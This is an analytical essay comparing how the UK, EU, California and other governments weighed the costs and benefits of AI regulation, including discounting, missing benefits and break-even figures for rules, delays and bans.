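|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | £203.4m | £35.9m | −£167.6m |
| Legal duty and central team | £387.0m | £35.9m | −£351.1m |
| New regulator and EU-style rules | £7,566.7m | £56.7m | −£7,510.1m |

On these totals, the government should have done nothing, which has a net present value of zero. It instead preferred the middle option, whose net present value is £183.5m lower than that of the voluntary option.

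The only benefit in the totals is extra profit for AI companies, which officials expected to sell more if the public trusted AI more. They asked experts how far each option would raise trust on a five-point scale, and used 0.05 points for the two milder options. They then assumed that 40% of this change would affect how risky people thought it was to buy AI products, and that each point of perceived risk changed sales by 12%. With AI revenues of £11.2bn and a 10% profit margin, the gain in the first year is

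0.05 × 40% × 12% × £11,232m × 10% = £2.7m

Greater willingness to share data adds about £0.1m. The 12% comes from a study of online shopping, and officials rated it as weak evidence. Under their most favourable assumptions, the benefit rises to £121.6m over ten years, but the middle option still loses £265.4m.

None of this measures whether the rules protect anybody. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology rated the reduction in harm to consumers as low for the voluntary option, medium for the middle one and high for the strict one, but gave it no money value. Officials expected the strict option's bans to affect about 110 firms, and counted £483.7m of lost profit over ten years as a cost. They counted no benefit from preventing the harm those firms' products would have done, so banning a system that manipulates children would make the total worse.

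The cost estimates have little evidence behind them. Compliance accounts for £6.7bn of the strict option's £7.6bn cost, and it depends on how many businesses would have to act and how much each would spend. The list of assumptions gives the source for these figures as "No evidence to support this estimate". Officials assumed that 40% of the roughly 573,000 businesses using AI would have to comply with the strict rules, at half the cost an AI company would face. Those businesses account for £513m of the £562m first-year compliance cost. Officials also assumed that 8% of systems would be high-risk. If the share were 33%, as a survey of European start-ups suggested, the strict option would lose £21.9bn.

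Among AI companies, those with fewer than 50 staff earn 29% of the revenue but would pay 70% of the direct costs of the middle option. The cost to each small company is modest, at about £1,000 in the first year.

### What could have changed the British result

Officials estimated the value of two other benefits but left both out of the total. For one, the consultancy Frontier Economics started from an estimate that workplace discrimination costs the British economy £127bn. If AI caused 1% of that, and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be £127m, which the consultancy reported as roughly £100m.

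Officials could not say what period this covered, because the report behind the £127bn was no longer online. If the benefit were £100m a year for ten years, its present value would be about £830m at a 3.5% discount rate, which would turn the middle option's loss into a gain of about £480m. If the £100m came only once, the option would still lose about £250m.

The other benefit was regulatory clarity. Officials thought that clearer rules might lead businesses to spend an extra £2bn to £4bn a year on AI by 2025. Much of that would pay for staff and equipment, so the spending is not itself a benefit. At the 10% profit margin used for the trust calculation, it would produce £200m to £400m a year in profit, around a hundred times the estimated benefit from trust. These figures are very rough, as is the figure of a twentieth of a point for trust.

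It would have been more useful to calculate how much harm each option must prevent to break even. The middle option would have to prevent a little over £40m of harm a year, or about 60p per UK resident, and the strict option roughly £900m a year, or £13 per resident. A minister can judge whether a rule is worth 60p per resident a year without an exact estimate of the harm AI does.

British courts already put a monetary value on some of that harm. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology cites a scale of damages for discrimination that runs from £900 for a minor incident to £42,900 for the most serious, on top of any financial loss. Preventing about 1,600 cases a year would offset the middle option's entire loss if each were valued at £25,700, the bottom of the range for serious cases.

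The assessment lists the effect on employment only as "unclear". Officials cited earlier government research, which found that the most plausible assumption was a "broadly neutral long-term effect" of AI on jobs. That research also forecast worse outcomes for low-paid workers than for skilled ones, and for northern England and the Midlands than for London. Officials then assumed that the effect on jobs would hardly differ between the options. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of their analysis, in which the middle option speeds up AI adoption and the strict option deters it.

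The entry for carbon is "NA". Officials thought higher emissions were likely to be the biggest environmental effect of more AI use, but had too little data to estimate them. They quoted one estimate that training a large language model emits about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Researchers at Google considered that figure at least 100 times too high. Even at 300 tonnes, and at the $210 a tonne that the American government once used, the damage would be $63,000 per model. Training a hundred such models would barely have changed the total. Running the models could do much more damage, especially if clearer rules led far more businesses to use them.

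### Why Britain chose the middle option anyway

Officials judged the options against three aims: economic growth, public trust and British leadership in AI. They thought that regulators would act on the principles more reliably under a legal duty than voluntarily, and that a central team would stop them from contradicting each other. Those are sensible reasons to spend an extra £183.5m, but they are not based on the net present value.

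Officials cited the strict option's cost as a reason to reject it, arguing that the cost was so uncertain that the burden on business could be even larger than the estimated £7.2bn. They did not count the uncertainty about benefits in the option's favour, although they had rated the reduction in harm as high and it could also have been larger than expected.

As planned, the government initially launched the framework without the legal duty, and in February 2024 it decided not to add the duty for the time being. Britain therefore got voluntary principles with some central support, a mixture that officials had not costed as a separate option.

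### How the European Commission priced the AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) also compared several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for every AI system. The Commission preferred mandatory rules for "high-risk" systems only, such as software that scores exams, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated the cost of each requirement separately for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

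| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Quality of data | €2,763 |
| Documentation | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |

These add up to €29,277, or 17% of the cost of development. The Commission then removed the cost of accuracy and robustness, since companies already have to make sure their products work. It also removed the cost of human oversight, which the companies using AI would pay, not the ones selling it. That left €10,780. The Commission cut this by about a third to allow for other things companies would do anyway, to get €6,000 to €7,000 per system, which it treated as 4% to 5% of development costs.

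To get a total for the EU, the Commission applied that percentage to a high forecast of €65bn in AI investment in 2025, which gives about €3bn. It guessed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, so the rules would cost between €100m and €500m. Outside checks on some of those systems would add about €100m. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives figures for the costs but not for the benefits, such as greater safety and legal certainty.

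The €100m to €500m figure covers a single year, and the European Commission used no discount rate or net present value to compare the options. This makes human oversight look like a smaller part of the cost than it is. The Commission estimated that oversight would cost a company using high-risk AI €5,000 to €8,000 every year, while the developer would pay its €6,000 to €7,000 only once. Over ten years, at the 4% discount rate the Commission then recommended, the oversight cost has a present value of €41,000 to €65,000.

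British officials costed almost the same rules as the Commission for their strict option and used the same supporting study, but their estimate of £562m for Britain in 2023 is higher than the top of the Commission's range for the entire EU. Very little of the difference comes from the rules themselves. The officials put the cost of a high-risk system at about £37,000 because they included accuracy testing, human oversight and outside checks, and they counted costs to businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it.

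The Commission described the effects on jobs and energy but did not put numbers on them. It expected greater trust to lead companies to use more AI, which would destroy some jobs, create others and change many more, "with the net balance uncertain". Using more AI would also take more electricity, though more efficient farms, factories and transport would save some.

### The dispute over €30bn

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a far higher figure, saying that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30bn by 2025. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the supporting study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

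CEPS thought its critics had probably multiplied 17% by a high forecast of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The Commission's figures support this, since the forecast totals €182bn and 17% of that is €30.9bn. CEPS objected that the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were 10% of the total. That alone reduces the cost to €3.1bn. It also objected that the 17% applies only to companies that don't already do any of the required work. Using the Commission's 4% to 5% instead reduces the cost to between €0.7bn and €0.9bn over the five years.

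So the €30bn estimate was far too high. It also included years in which the Act was still a proposal, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. But the Commission's figure understates the total cost. About a third of the drop from €29,277 to roughly €6,500 per system comes from leaving out human oversight, which companies would still have to pay for.

The Center for Data Innovation had better support for its warning that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that its study had put the cost of a quality management system, a formal set of procedures for checking products, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Only a company without such a system would pay the full amount, and it could use the same system for later products. Still, even the low set-up estimate exceeds the €174,000 of value that the average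 small or medium-sized European business adds in a year. The Commission left the set-up cost out of its total because it assumed that companies facing outside checks would already have a system.

### What the Commission's own reviewers said

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the European Commission's impact assessments before the Commission publishes them. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) shows that the board rejected the first draft of the AI Act assessment after a meeting in December 2020. Among other complaints, the board could not tell how large the costs would be for the systems covered, or whether those costs would shut small companies out of the market. It approved a revised draft in March 2021 but said the draft still did not clearly justify its cost levels, and asked officials to explain where and why their figures differed from the supporting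 study.

The board raised no such objection to the missing benefits. The table attached to its opinion lists the reduction in risks to safety and rights as "not quantifiable", meaning impossible to calculate. It lists greater trust as "not directly quantifiable", meaning calculable with much more data or many more assumptions.

A year later the board was more demanding about a separate proposal on who should pay when AI causes damage. In the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), it told officials to better justify their claim that unquantified benefits to business outweighed the quantified costs. Businesses themselves seemed to disagree with that claim. The board did not raise this objection to the AI Act, though critics could have made much the same complaint about it.

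The liability proposal did include some figures for benefits. Officials estimated that legal certainty would add €500m to €1.1bn to the value of the European AI market, while insurance premiums would rise by €5m to €16m a year. They based the market estimate on an assumed 5% gain across the affected part of the market, and the board pointed out that the underlying study had not modelled the options under consideration. Commission researchers estimated the effect on people's welfare for one product, robot vacuum cleaners, at a gain of €30m to €54m.

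Officials had no estimate of how much more compensation victims would receive. Most of the products were not yet on the market, so nobody had records of the damage they caused. Any government that regulates a technology early will have this problem, because it must act before the harm shows up in the data.

### Rights that a larger benefit would not outweigh

A money value might not have mattered for some parts of the AI Act. The European Commission gives the example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if its developer did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. The Commission says the right to equal treatment prevails over the lost business in such a case, which treats the right as a limit on what companies may do.

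A limit like that does not settle how many systems the rules should cover or how much checking those systems need. On these questions the Commission did rely on costs. It judged that rules for all AI would protect people better than rules for high-risk systems alone. But it called the broader rules disproportionate, because they would cost about €3bn in 2025, plus €1bn to €3bn for checks, and most of the additional systems posed little risk. As in Britain, the cost estimate helped to rule out the strictest option, but the choice among the others was a matter of judgement.

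In a footnote, the Commission mentions a much more favourable estimate from the European Parliament's research service, which expected common EU rules on the ethics of AI to add €295bn to GDP and create 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national rules. The GDP gain is hundreds of times the estimated cost of compliance. The Commission did not use this estimate to compare the options, which was probably wise, because it depends heavily on a baseline in which countries would otherwise pass conflicting laws.

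The high-risk rules would need to prevent about €600m of harm in 2025, or around €1.30 per EU resident, to cover the costs of compliance and checks at the top of the Commission's range. Including the cost of human oversight would raise that figure.

### California's audits and automated decisions

California's calculation covers more of the economy. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examines a package of rules for the California Privacy Protection Agency. The rules would require companies to audit their cybersecurity and assess the risks of how they use personal data, and would give consumers a right to opt out of some automated decisions. The researchers put the cost into a model of the state's economy and projected the effects from 2027 to 2036.

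In the first year, businesses pay $3.5bn, mostly for staff time. In the model, this reduces investment by $31bn, the state's economic output by $27bn and full-time jobs by 98,000. The losses then shrink, and the economy eventually grows larger than it would have been without the rules.

Each dollar of compliance therefore reduces investment by almost nine dollars. Behnke and colleagues explain that companies invest according to their profit margins, which the new costs reduce. But most of the cost comes at the start, and a company planning a ten-year investment should care about its profits over all ten years. The initial drop in investment in the model looks too large, unless many of the affected companies are short of cash.

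The later recovery also has a narrow basis, because the growth in the model comes only from preventing cybercrime, such as data theft and fraud. Behnke and colleagues conclude that the benefits of stronger privacy "far outweigh these costs in the long run", but they describe the vast majority of the benefits as impossible to quantify and discuss them in words.

This matters most for the package's AI rules. Security audits may well stop criminals from stealing data. Letting someone opt out of an automated decision about a job or a loan protects that person in other ways, but it will hardly reduce hacking. The AI rules therefore add to the model's costs but add very little to its benefits. California could have improved the model's result by dropping the AI rules and keeping the audits, even if the AI rules were the most valuable part of the package.

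If the cybercrime savings began in the second year and stayed constant until 2036, they would need to reach about $450m a year to repay the initial $3.5bn at a 3% discount rate, or about $540m a year at 7%. They would also need to cover any continuing compliance costs.

The benefits also depend on enforcement, and the agency planned to spend very little on it. It expected documents from more than 52,000 businesses and budgeted $63,000 a year for half of one analyst's time to handle them. If every business filed once a year, the analyst would have just over a minute for each. A company has less reason to do its risk assessment well if it expects nobody to read it. Answering consumers' complaints would cost another $66,000.

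The agency also considered a looser package, which would cost businesses 31% less, and a stricter one, which would cost 83% more. Behnke and colleagues thought the proposed rules struck a good balance between consumers' privacy and the importance of the technology industry to the state. In 2025 the agency adopted a narrower version, which covers automated decisions only when the technology replaces human judgement entirely or almost entirely. The $3.5bn estimate therefore applies to broader rules than the ones California adopted.

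### Early costs and late benefits

Banning the invented AI programme would bring benefits before costs. The rules in these three assessments mostly do the opposite. They let companies keep developing AI but require them to test, document and explain it, so companies pay at the start and the public avoids harm later.

Discounting makes such rules harder to justify. If a testing rule cost £1bn now and prevented £3bn of harm in year 30, its benefits would exceed its cost at a 3% discount rate but not at 7%, as with the invented programme. An analyst who counted only the first ten years would record a loss of £1bn at any discount rate.

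However, the discount rate made little difference to the British result. The middle option's regular costs average £44.8m a year before discounting and its benefits £4.3m, so its costs would exceed its benefits at 0% as well as at 7%. The missing benefits mattered far more, because preventing a harm that hasn't been given a money value adds nothing to the total at any discount rate.

| | Britain, 2023 | EU, 2021 | California, 2024 |
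|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Ten years, discounted at 3.5% | One year, 2025 | Ten years, 2027 to 2036 |
| Cost of the preferred rules | £387m | €100m to €500m, plus about €100m for checks | $3.5bn in the first year |
| Benefits with a money value | AI companies' profits from greater trust | None | Less cybercrime |
| Main benefits without one | Less harm to consumers, clearer rules | Safety, rights, trust | Privacy, control over automated decisions |
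| Who pays | Mostly small businesses, and the government | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Businesses that handle personal data |
| Jobs | "Unclear" | In words only | 98,000 fewer at first, then a recovery |
| What decided | Judgement against three policy aims; cost ruled out the strict option | Judgement of effectiveness; cost ruled out covering all AI | Judgement of the balance between privacy and industry |

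## Policy documents that weigh AI's benefits and harms without a full calculation

Most AI policy documents list benefits and harms, sometimes with large figures, but don't include a net present value. Governments settle the conflict between benefits and harms by one of four rules. Under balancing, officials judge whether the benefits are worth the harms without putting both in the same unit. Under minimum protections, they let a project go ahead if it has certain safeguards, whatever the size of the benefit. Under an outright ban, they forbid the project even if the benefit is large. Under deferral, they leave things as they are until they know more.

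Each rule could lead to a different decision on the invented programme. A minister balancing benefits against harms might decide that new medicines in 30 years are worth £1bn of harm now. Under minimum protections, the programme might pass only if displaced workers could retrain and poor households got help with their power bills. A ban would stop the programme if it used medical records without consent, and deferral would delay it until trials had finished. None of these decisions needs a discount rate, but each implies some view of what the later benefit is worth.

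### Britain puts off copyright reform

AI developers train their models on billions of texts and images, many of them under copyright. British law usually requires permission to copy such works for commercial training in the UK, so the leading developers train their models elsewhere. The UK government's impact assessment *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) compares four options. The government could leave the law alone, require licences for all training (even for models trained abroad and offered in Britain), allow training without permission, or allow it unless the copyright owner opts out.

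The main benefit is £55bn to £140bn of extra output in 2030 from AI adoption across the economy. Officials took this from an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth. The creative industries, which produced £146bn in 2024, are at risk. The two figures are similar in size but not directly comparable, because the first is a projected gain and the second is a sector's total output, not its expected loss.

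The £146bn is everything the creative industries produce, while the AI figure is an increase. No option would close down publishing, music and film, or switch AI adoption on or off. The figures also overlap. About £62bn of the £146bn comes from software and computer services, which include AI companies. Creative businesses would also share in the gains from adoption, since 43% of them already used AI in December 2025, compared with 25% of all businesses. The difference in years hardly matters, because discounting the AI figure from 2030 to 2026 at 3% lowers it by 11%, which is small compared with the gap between £55bn and £140bn.

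It would be fairer to compare the changes that a new law would cause. About 1% of British businesses say that copyright risk is preventing or delaying their use of AI. If copyright reduced the gain from AI adoption by 1%, the loss in 2030 would be £0.55bn to £1.4bn. The creative industries, excluding software, produce £84bn, so a change of 0.7% to 1.7% in their output would be worth the same amount. On these figures, neither side clearly outweighs the other. The 1% is a rough guide, because a bank and a corner shop each count as one business, and a firm that delays using AI may still adopt it later.

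The effect on Britain also depends on who pays for the licences. If a British developer pays a British publisher, the payment is a transfer and cancels out in the national total. But the 14 or so major deals that UK-based content owners reportedly made in 2024 were with four AI companies, all American. A law that ended such payments would therefore cost Britain that income. Companies rarely disclose the terms, so the loss is hard to estimate.

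If Britain required licences for everything, foreign companies might withdraw their models. Officials cite Meta's decision in 2024 to keep a new Llama model out of the EU, but add that the EU's later transparency rules have not driven leading models away. Training data made up only about 1% of global AI investment in 2024, so developers could probably afford to pay much more for it. If foreign companies did withdraw their models, much of the £55bn to £140bn might be at risk. The assessment gives no probability of withdrawal, although that probability could easily determine which option is best.

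Officials did not put a monetary value on any option or name a preferred one. They said it was unclear whether AI would help workers or displace them, and mentioned energy mainly as a cost for developers. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same day, says ministers will not change the law "until we are confident" that the changes would meet their objectives. Ministers had previously favoured the opt-out, but dropped it after most respondents to a public consultation rejected it.

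Waiting is valuable if it brings useful evidence, and here it probably will. American courts are deciding whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission, the EU already has an opt-out that Britain can study, and the government has commissioned its own research. But the assessment sets no deadline for a decision. Meanwhile, Britain keeps its existing law, even though officials had found that it did not meet the government's aims of control, transparency and access.

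The wait can hurt both artists and AI developers. In a survey of artists, 22% said that developers had used their work to train AI and 63% did not know whether they had, so most could not ask for payment. UK-based companies developed about 11% of the world's notable AI models from 2010 to 2014 and none in 2025. Copyright, energy costs and a shortage of computing power may each explain part of that decline.

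### The cost-benefit study that nobody can read

The government did commission a full cost-benefit analysis of the same four options, covering 2025 to 2035, but has not published it. Towse, who played a minor part in the analysis, describes it in *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*. The culture department asked Towse not to reveal the conclusions, but Towse calls their broad outline fairly obvious: the more the law protects the creative industries, the more slowly the economy grows.

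In Towse's view, this result depends on comparing real data with hopes. Statisticians have measured the creative industries for at least 20 years, while the AI figures are extrapolated from about two years of data on a very new industry. In the published assessment, officials started with the AI sector's output of £11.8bn in 2024 and assumed growth of 10% to 40% a year, so their estimates for 2030 ranged from £20bn to £90bn.

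Over the period of the unpublished study, the same growth rates would take the AI sector to between £34bn and £478bn in 2035. On past trends, the creative industries would add £60bn a year by then. AI companies would add less than half that amount at 10% growth, and almost eight times that amount at 40%. An analyst could therefore conclude that either industry matters more for growth, depending on the AI growth rate they choose.

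Towse also objects to what the method leaves out. Workers' welfare counts only if losing their work makes them consume less. An illustrator's move to a noncreative job with the same pay would not count as a loss. A survey for the study found that consumers prefer creative work by humans, though that may change as they get used to AI. Sector-wide totals also hide large differences between industries. Towse cites projections that in 2030, unlicensed copying and competition from AI could affect 65% of publishing's output but only 9% of music and performing arts.

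The ten-year horizon may also bias the result. British copyright generally lasts for 70 years after an author's death, and a publisher may invest in a novel that sells for decades. If weaker protection led to fewer new books, much of the loss would come after 2035. Many of AI's benefits would also come after 2035, so a longer horizon would not necessarily favour authors.

These objections count more against this study than against the idea of doing one. Towse accepts that the exercise "lays bare the sort of assumptions" that analysts need to reach a result, and thinks it would be naïve to ignore the complexities it reveals. However, only people who are allowed to read the study can examine its assumptions.

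### Europe delays its high-risk rules

The EU has also deferred some AI rules, although they were already law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products such as medical devices, according to the trade association Leaseurope. In *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Parliamentary Research Service therefore expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

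The delay was a response to late technical standards, which are supposed to tell companies how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that compliance and outside checks would cost 34% more without the standards. It applied that percentage to the Commission's 2021 cost estimate of €200m to €600m a year and concluded that waiting would save €68m to €204m a year.

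The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.3% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 26.7% expected 20% to 50%. The others gave no figure. Using 80% for the highest group and the midpoint for the other two gives the Commission's average:

0.2 × 80% + 0.133 × 65% + 0.267 × 35% = 34%

This calculation treats the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as if they expected no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to 57% and the saving to between €113m and €340m a year. But the percentages could have come from a sample of only 15 companies, so neither average is reliable.

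The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297m to €433m a year. The largest saving, €223m, would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Officials assumed that this duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000. The Commission and national governments would encourage training instead. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argues that they could hardly do this without spending money themselves. The think tank also notes that companies which prepared for the original date may now face extra costs, which the Commission did not count.

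The Commission also did not quantify the main harm from the delay, which is that people go without the Act's protection for longer. Its officials accepted that better protection of fundamental rights might come later, but decided that the delay "appears proportionate". They reasoned that rules companies could not follow, or could follow only at extreme cost, would restrict the freedom to run a business. However, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), from the same day, predicts no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights.

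Officials could have used their own figures to calculate how much lost protection would cancel out the savings from waiting. If waiting saves only the extra cost caused by missing standards, it is worthwhile as long as the lost protection is valued at less than €68m to €204m a year, or 15 to 45 cents per EU resident. If companies avoid the whole cost of compliance during the delay, the limit rises to €268m to €804m a year, or about 60 cents to €1.80 per resident. Rules without standards might also protect people less well, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

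The Commission did no impact assessment because it saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept, because there were at least two. The Commission had proposed that the duties start when standards became available, or by a final date at the latest, while the law that passed has fixed dates. Officials could also have compared a shorter delay, or one that left out the most dangerous uses.

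In a smaller change, the Commission proposed to stop requiring companies that judge their own systems exempt from the high-risk rules to record them in a public database. This would save about 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year. Preventing about five serious cases of discrimination a year would be enough to outweigh that saving, if each case is valued at the amounts British courts award. The Jacques Delors Centre says that without the database, regulators would find it harder to spot companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

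*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the delay for the opposite reason. It argues that the Act's duties for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment only postponed them. If so, companies will face the same problem in December 2027. Delay makes most sense as a response to the missing standards, which should eventually arrive, but it doesn't settle whether the duties are worth the burden they impose.

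### National plans that start from the benefits

National AI plans are much broader than a single law and usually involve even less calculation. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) for the government. It recommends a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, and zones where developers can get planning permission and electricity for data centres more quickly. When ministers accepted the plan, they cited an estimate, based on IMF figures, that AI could be worth up to an average of £47bn a year over a decade.

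Clifford's guiding principle for the British plan was to "be on the side of innovators". The plan treats work mainly as a matter of skills and calls for tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, but it does not estimate how many people might lose their jobs. On energy, Clifford asked the government to reduce the environmental risks of AI infrastructure, and ministers set up a council of energy and technology companies to advise them. But the ministers gave no figure for power bills or emissions to compare with the £47bn.

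The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) promises that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". It also tells the Department of Labor to study job losses from AI and help pay for rapid retraining, a sensible precaution in case AI does replace workers. To supply AI with more energy, the plan favours keeping existing power stations open, building new ones and issuing permits faster, and it dismisses climate concerns as "dogma". It resolves most conflicts in favour of winning a global race for AI.

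China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target in its "AI Plus" opinions (August 2025) of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure use, which may or may not make anyone better off. The opinions go further than the British plan on jobs, requiring officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications, steer innovation towards uses that create jobs and reduce the shock to employment. They also treat electricity as a resource to coordinate with data and computing power.

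All three governments balance benefits against harms, but they have largely decided in advance that the benefits take priority. They set dates for their goals, mostly 2030, but give no dates or amounts for job losses and energy costs. A national plan can reasonably leave detailed calculations to the projects that follow it. But officials may then appraise one data centre at a time, without anyone adding up their combined effect on power bills. Separate appraisals could easily miss price rises like those in PJM's auctions, which came from the combined demand of many data centres.

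### Safeguards that an agency can waive

In the United States, *M-25-21*, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who run it, provide human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't follow these minimum practices must stop using the system.

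Suppose an agency wants to use AI to process disability claims. The system would cut the average wait by ten days but would wrongly refuse one claimant in 500. The agency would have to document both effects and let claimants appeal. It would not have to show that the shorter wait is worth the wrongful refusals, or put a dollar value on either. Even a large saving of time would not excuse the agency from offering appeals, and a system with almost no benefit could still meet these requirements.

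The exception is a waiver, which lets an agency weigh benefits against harms. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after deciding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB, review it every year and publish a summary.

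Some flexibility is useful. For example, requiring human review of every alert from a system that detects cyberattacks might leave a hospital's records exposed for hours. But the officer who decides works for the agency that wants to use the system, and "unacceptable" has no fixed meaning. Publishing the summaries helps because outsiders can see which protections an agency gave up and why, but an independent reviewer would be a stronger check.

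### Uses that governments simply forbid

The amendment that delayed Europe's rules for high-risk AI systems also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented, according to MLex's *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026). The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, a year before the postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.

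A ban like this rests on the view that people's rights limit what others may do, so the profits of a company that makes such images have no weight. Britain's 2023 assessment included such profits but not the harm prevented. Almost any ban would fail if judged that way.

Bans work best when nearly everybody agrees that the use is wrong and lawmakers can define it clearly. Even then, officials must decide how much developers of a general image generator have to do to prevent misuse, and stricter filters will also block some innocent pictures. The drawbacks of filtering matter for that decision, even if they have no bearing on whether the harmful images should be legal.

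### When leaving out the calculation is reasonable

The best argument for avoiding a calculation is that an incomplete one can be more misleading than none at all, as Britain's 2023 totals might have been. The Digital Omnibus has a similar problem even without a net present value, because the Commission gives the savings in euros but describes the lost protection only in words.

Policymakers may also lack the time for a full calculation. When the Commission published its proposal in November 2025, companies were less than nine months from a deadline they said they could not meet, and a long study might have finished after it passed. A full analysis would also waste effort if ministers had already ruled out one of the options on principle.

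Ministers who avoid the calculation still make the trade-off. A government that delays protection to save €68m has implicitly decided that the protection is worth less than that. The lack of a figure also makes it harder to check later whether the decision was right. In 2028, the Commission could compare companies' actual savings with its forecast, but it has no forecast of the harm to compare with what happens to job applicants in the meantime.

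Organised groups can also have more influence when there are no figures. Britain's copyright consultation received 11,520 responses, many of them based on templates that interested groups had circulated. The responses show that many creators strongly oppose an exception, but the number of responses does not measure the harm. People who might gain from AI in the 2030s, some of whom are still children, had little reason to respond.

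Omitting a full calculation can also create legal risks. The Jacques Delors Centre explains that the EU's Court of Justice does not always require a formal impact assessment, but does expect lawmakers to have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The centre doubts that the Commission's document provides enough. If a court agreed, companies that had relied on the delay could face the uncertainty that the delay was meant to remove.

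Officials can avoid many of these problems by calculating a break-even figure, which they can do in an afternoon. They should also say when each effect is likely to occur. Bans on clear abuses don't need this analysis, but it would have improved most of the decisions in the table.

| Document | Benefits and when | Harms and when | Same unit? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK copyright assessment, 2026 | £55bn to £140bn of output from AI adoption in 2030 | Lost income and control for creators, now and later | Partly; output figures that measure different things | Deferral, with no deadline |
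| EU Digital Omnibus, delay | €68m to €204m a year in compliance costs, during the delay | Later protection of rights, until December 2027 or August 2028 | No; savings in euros, protection in words | Deferral to fixed dates, which the Commission judged "proportionate" |
| EU Digital Omnibus, ban | Protection from sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, from December 2026 | Lost business for makers of such tools, from the same date | Not needed | Outright ban |
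| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | Up to £47bn a year on average over a decade | Need for new skills, energy use; no dates | No | Balancing, on the side of innovators |
| America's AI Action Plan, 2025 | Growth and global leadership; no firm date | Job losses to study, strain on the grid; no dates | No | Balancing, with priority for winning the race |
| China's "AI Plus" opinions, 2025 | Adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Risks to employment; no dates | No | Balancing, with checks on employment risk |
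| US memorandum M-25-21, 2025 | Better public services, once a system is in use | Harm to rights or safety, once a system is in use | Not required | Minimum protections, which the agency's chief AI officer can waive |
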